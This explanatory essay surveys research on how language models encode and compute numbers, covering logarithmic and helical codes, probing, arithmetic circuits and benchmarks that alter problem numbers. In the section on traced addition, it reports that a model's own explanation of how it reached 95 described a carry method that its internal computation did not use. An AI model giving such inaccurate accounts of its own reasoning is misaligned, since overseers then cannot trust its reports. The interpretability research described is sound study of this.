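An unseen token is a symbol that never appeared in the training text. Some models have a separate token for every number up to 999. If the token for 947 had never appeared, its input embedding would be untrained, so nothing in the embedding would indicate that 947 lies between 946 and 948.

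An unseen number is a string of familiar pieces in a new order. The number 48,170,362,915 may be absent from a model's training text, but each of its digits and three-digit groups surely appears there many times. A model can copy such a number, or compare it with another, one piece at a time. This is recombination, and it doesn't require the model to represent the number's size.

An unseen magnitude is an amount that the training text never mentions in any form. Only an unseen magnitude is held out in the same sense as a 12.5-pixel radius.

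Testers can easily produce unseen strings. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ twenty-digit numbers, so even if a training set contained a hundred trillion of them, a randomly chosen one would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. Showing that a token or magnitude was absent from training is much harder. A tokeniser's list of tokens may be public, but it doesn't show how often each token occurred in private training text. To rule out the magnitude 570, someone would have to search that text for "570", "5.7 × 10²", "five hundred and seventy" and every other way of expressing it. Testers also can't deliberately choose an amount larger than any in training, because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows the largest one.

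Models can also give wrong answers about numbers made of familiar pieces. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that common tokenisers split numbers by which characters often occur together, not by place value. They often split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. Some models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, as one would by comparing 11 with 9. Such a model may order whole numbers perfectly and still combine them wrongly in a decimal.

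### A code ordered by size

The smallest difference people can notice between two amounts is roughly proportional to the amounts, a regularity known as Weber's law. A logarithmic code would produce it, because pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally far apart on a logarithmic scale. For example, the codes for 10 and 20 would be as far apart as the codes for 100 and 200.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for such a code in two open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and a model from the French company Mistral, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences, recorded the models' internal activity, and measured the distance between the codes for every pair. Two of the formulas fitted to these distances were

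*d* = *a* + *b*·|*m* − *n*| and *d* = *a* + *b*·|log *m* − log *n*|.

In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic formula explained 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances, while the linear one explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic formula also fitted better in every layer Cacioli counted, in both models and later in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

The codes distinguish sizes even among numbers with the same digit count, such as 20 and 90. Larger numbers tend to have more digits, but when Cacioli separated the two influences, log-magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation and digit count 8% to 15%.

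A model could have this order in its codes without using it. When asked which of two numbers in ordinary digits was larger, Llama was right 99.9% of the time. Mistral's codes had the same logarithmic spacing, but it scored 50.0% because it chose its answer by position.

Cacioli also moved Llama's internal activity along the direction that tracked log-magnitude while the model compared amounts such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In an early layer, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as moving in a random direction. In the late layer with the clearest logarithmic spacing, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. This is weak evidence that the comparison does not use the clearest logarithmic code. The direction came from a probe with 4,096 adjustable weights fitted to only 26 numbers, so the probe could have fitted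 random codes perfectly. The later layers might also use size in a way that moving along a single direction does not affect.

A logarithmic code makes some calculations awkward. The midpoint between the codes for 100 and 400 represents 200, not their average, 250. Adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so a readout that added the codes would multiply the numbers.

### A code made of waves

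Sinusoidal codes suit addition better, because adding two numbers adds their angles. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined the number embeddings of eight open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The team split each model's embeddings into waves that repeat at regular intervals along the number line, and found that all eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The exact figure means little, because the team chose the largest count at which the models agreed perfectly. But embeddings for other pieces of text did not match in this way.

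They also built a probe that reads numbers from 0 to 999 out of a model's inner layers. It scores each possible value *r* by

Σⱼ *u*ⱼ·*a*ⱼ·sin(φⱼ + *f*ⱼ·*r*),

where the *u*ⱼ are readings from the model's activity, and the probe learns the height *a*ⱼ, starting point φⱼ and frequency *f*ⱼ of each wave. The value with the highest score is the probe's answer. Unlike a classifier with separate weights for every value, this probe can recognise a value missing from its training, because the formula gives a score for any *r*. On numbers left out of the probe's training, it was over 90% accurate in most of the layers and models tested. The language models themselves had surely seen all these numbers, so the result shows that their codes follow a regular pattern, not that the pattern extends to unseen values.

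Longer numbers are a harder test. In a small Llama model, the activity at a number's last token identified the token just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (here, a billion or more) and was close to zero for the token five places back. A long unseen number may therefore consist of familiar tokens that the model does not combine into a single representation.

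### How one code can have both patterns

According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes number codes that lie along a helix, a corkscrew shape. As the number grows, its code moves steadily in one direction while circling with periods such as 10, for the last digit, and 2, for whether the number is odd or even. Moving a model's activity to another number's place on the helix changed the model's output accordingly.

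The trend in that account is linear, while Cacioli's is logarithmic. Cacioli suggests that methods differ in what they detect, because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches. With a logarithmic trend and a single circle, the code for *n* could be

(log₁₀ *n*, 0.1·cos 36°*n*, 0.1·sin 36°*n*).

The squared distance between the codes for *m* and *n* is then

(log₁₀ *m* − log₁₀ *n*)² + 0.02·(1 − cos 36°(*m* − *n*)).

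| Numbers | Distance due to size | Distance due to the circle | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 31 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 30 and 35 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 30 and 40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 30 and 300 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The distance between nearby numbers depends mostly on the circle, while the distance between numbers far apart depends mostly on size. A readout could estimate a number's size from the trend and find its last digit from the circle.

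Cacioli's test was poorly suited to finding such circles. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 were multiples of ten, which all fall at the same point on any circle with a period of 2, 5 or 10. Cacioli planned to check separately for waves only if the other formulas fitted badly, and they fitted well enough that the check never took place. The study's support for a logarithmic trend is therefore compatible with Štefánik's waves.

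### What probes find and what models answer

A probe may recover a number that the model itself handles badly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to predict a number's logarithm from the activity of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On artificial questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", the best probe for a Mistral model had an *R*² above 0.998 and a typical error of 2.3% of the number. On scientific papers, the best *R*² was 0.51 and the typical error was 19%.

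The near-perfect result depended partly on the fixed wording and notation of the questions. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals reached an *R*² of 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. Training on both solved this problem, so a probe can find a common scale, but training on one notation was not enough. Numbers in papers also play many roles, such as measurements, dates and statistics, and Yuchi and colleagues suspect that models represent these in different directions.

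Another set of probes predicted which of the two numbers in a question was larger. The next table compares the probes' accuracy with that of the models' own answers after one solved example. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Model's answer | Probe on its activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% |
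| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |

The comparison favours the probes, which learned from 8,000 labelled questions while the models received one example. Mistral usually chose the second number, which was the correct answer's position in the example. Training the seven small models on the same 8,000 questions raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. When training also required their activity to support an accurate probe, the average rose to 95%, with gains in six of the seven. Before this training, the models evidently had much of the information they needed, but their readouts did not use it for this question.

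The two GPT models, which OpenAI released in 2025, did much better, and they had to reply with only a number. They made errors more often when the two numbers were close. When the numbers differed by less than about 7%, the GPT models were right 75% to 85% of the time, while the small models were close to guessing. An imprecise representation of size would produce this pattern. A model that rewrote 5.7 × 10² as 570 and compared the digits would have no particular trouble with close pairs.

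### Accuracy and the frequency of numbers

If a model answers sums by retrieving stored cases, it should do best on numbers it saw often in training. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, could check this because they had the training text, a public collection called the Pile. On tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion, GPT-style models were more accurate on numbers that appeared more often in the text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of numbers than on the least frequent tenth.

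These models are old, and the link between their accuracy and how often numbers appear in training data does not show which method they used. Frequent numbers tend to be small, which makes sums easier. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in web pages and fitted a curve on which a number ten times as large is about six times rarer. An analog code could also be less precise for numbers with few training examples. However, the link between frequency and accuracy does rule out a single rule applied equally well to every number.

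### Two paths to one sum

Researchers have since looked inside language models to see how they do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, describes the method as a "bag of heuristics", in which individual units promote answers that fit a simple pattern. One unit, for example, most strongly promotes the tokens 5, 005 and 05, and the paper classifies it partly as a rule for results from 4 to 6. Such a unit cannot solve a sum alone, but several can narrow down the answer. If one promotes results in the forties and another promotes results ending in 2, together they promote 42.

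Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a complete sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, two paths worked in parallel:

- The approximate path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and indicated a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and indicated a sum ending in 5.

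Each path raised the scores of the answers that fitted it, and 95 fitted both. It is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The approximate path was off by 3, but numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so it can be off by almost 5 and still point to the correct answer.

The last-digit path is a lookup table for pairs of last digits. There are only 100 such ordered pairs, compared with 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The model can therefore find the last digit of 36 + 59 without having seen that sum, provided it has seen enough sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The approximate path uses the order of numbers, but it also contains units that each respond to one range of inputs, so it works much like a soft lookup table with overlapping entries.

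The same entry for 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared, and it reached 1995 by in effect adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The model therefore reuses the table in different calculations, which makes correct answers to unseen sums much less surprising.

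For numbers far larger than any in training, the last-digit table should still apply, but the approximate path might have no units for sums of that size. The model would then probably make errors in the leading digits but get the final digit right. For long numbers, the model also needs a way to get the middle digits right, which the traced example did not require.

When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer was the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The tracing showed no such procedure, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it handled a number.

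Other models appear to combine periodic parts in a similar way. *A geometric calculator*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, shows a model adding numbers on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, the model adds the remainders 1 and 3 on the circle with period 5 to get 4, and adds 6 and 8 on the circle with period 10, which wraps around to 4. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 cannot by themselves distinguish 4 from 14 or 24, so the model must use something else, such as a longer period or an approximate size, to identify the answer as 14.

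Štefánik and colleagues tested whether such codes affect the answers. When a model was about to give a wrong result, they blended its activity with an artificial code designed to represent the correct one. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The experimenters supplied the correct result, so the test shows that the readout responds to the code, but not that the model could have computed the result itself.

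### Changing the numbers in a known problem

Testers who cannot search a model's training text can take a problem the model has probably seen and change its numbers. A model that repeats a memorised answer will then be wrong. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of 8,500 school maths problems, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 language models tested tended to do worse on the variants, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that the models could not really reason.

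Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For phi-2, a small model, the difference disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its difficulty was with arithmetic.

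A change that misses statistical significance may still be real. With only 100 original questions, a model with a true accuracy of 85% would often score 3 or 4 points higher or lower by chance. Długosz and colleagues attribute the drop in two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, to patterns learned from the training data, mainly because they found no other explanation.

Having a model write a program to do the arithmetic does not always help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that the model it tested did the arithmetic in GSM-Symbolic reliably when it reasoned in words, and that writing programs was the method least robust to changes in the problems. If a model misreads a problem while turning it into code, the computer carries out the wrong calculation.

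Changing the numbers in a problem tests recombination more than generalisation to unseen values. A question about 7 boxes instead of 5 puts a familiar number in a new place. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that the change can also alter the problem itself. For example, 12 biscuits divide evenly among 4 children, but 13 do not.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests for lookup more directly. It takes problems a model can already solve without written reasoning, changes one number slightly, and checks whether the model still gives the old answer. A hard lookup table of whole problems would repeat the old answer because the altered problem is so close to the stored one. Other wrong answers suggest a different cause, such as a calculation error.

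### Newer models on altered problems

Newer small models still tend to score lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but training can raise their scores considerably. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B got 52.9% of the altered problems right. Training on worked solutions raised this to 70.7%, and training that focused on the logical relations in a problem raised it to 79.6%. With the second method, Qwen3-4B reached 78.4%. Llama's low initial score therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on how this kind of network handles new numbers.

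Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, extended the test to 15 languages and to newer open models, including Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Larger models did better, and so did models that reasoned in writing, though reasoning helped larger models less. Scores also depended on the language of the question. On problems that required the same mathematical operations, a model with 32 billion weights did about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-weight model did in English, so a low score on altered problems may have little to do with the numbers.

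A model can also get a problem wrong because the problem is flawed. Enevoldsen and colleagues generated 20 versions of every problem and reviewed each problem that Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from 2026, got wrong. Some were ambiguous. In one, the model had to work out how much more likely one result of a dice roll was than another, and the answer could be 200 percent or 25 percentage points.

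*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested other leading models by altering the reasoning supplied to them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 100% on maths problems whether or not the researchers removed steps from that reasoning or added unnecessary ones. These models evidently cope well with such changes, but the test did not change the numbers in the problems, so it cannot show whether the models had memorised any of the answers.

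### Invented scales and rotated spaces

A tester can also invent a scale that no training text could contain. Suppose a prompt lists 0, 20 and 80 °C as 10, 14 and 74 on a new scale, and defines the reading as 10 plus a constant times the square of the Celsius temperature. The correct reading at 40 °C is 26. A hard lookup table built from the examples in the prompt would return 14, and a straight line between the neighbouring examples would give 34. At 100 °C, the correct reading is 110, but the table would return 74 and extending the line from the last two examples would give 94.

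The model's training text certainly includes the number 40, but not its reading on this scale. To test whether the model can infer the rule from the examples, the tester would leave the formula out of the prompt. A correct answer would then be evidence that the model can fit curves in general, though it may have learned to do so from similar exercises in its training text.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) instead changed familiar spaces while preserving the relations within them. On an ordinary map, north is (0, 1), east is (1, 0) and south is (0, −1). If the tester rotates the map so that north is (1, 0) and east is (0, −1), south must be (−1, 0). A model that repeats memorised pairs will still answer (0, −1). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that GPT-3, the largest model tested, could generalise to rotated worlds after a few examples, while smaller models could not.

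*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a similar test with swapped, rotated and shuffled directions, and includes a check of whether the model can state the new directions. If it can but still places objects wrongly, the failure is in applying the new rule rather than understanding it.

Patel and Pavlick's colour test is closer to a test of graded quantities. Computers describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, so orange is (255, 165, 0). According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the model saw examples from one part of the colour range and then had to name colours from another. In the rotated version, every colour had a different code, but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. For example, moving each amount one place to the right would give orange the code (0, 255, 165), which normally means a bluish green.

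The correct name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time, with both the ordinary and the rotated codes. A model that had memorised the name for each code should have done much worse after the rotation, so memorisation cannot easily explain the result. But 36% is a modest score, and a model that ignored the codes and offered common colour names would score the same in both versions. Shuffling the codes at random can separate these explanations, because it would remove the order that an analog code needs but would not affect a model that only guesses common names.
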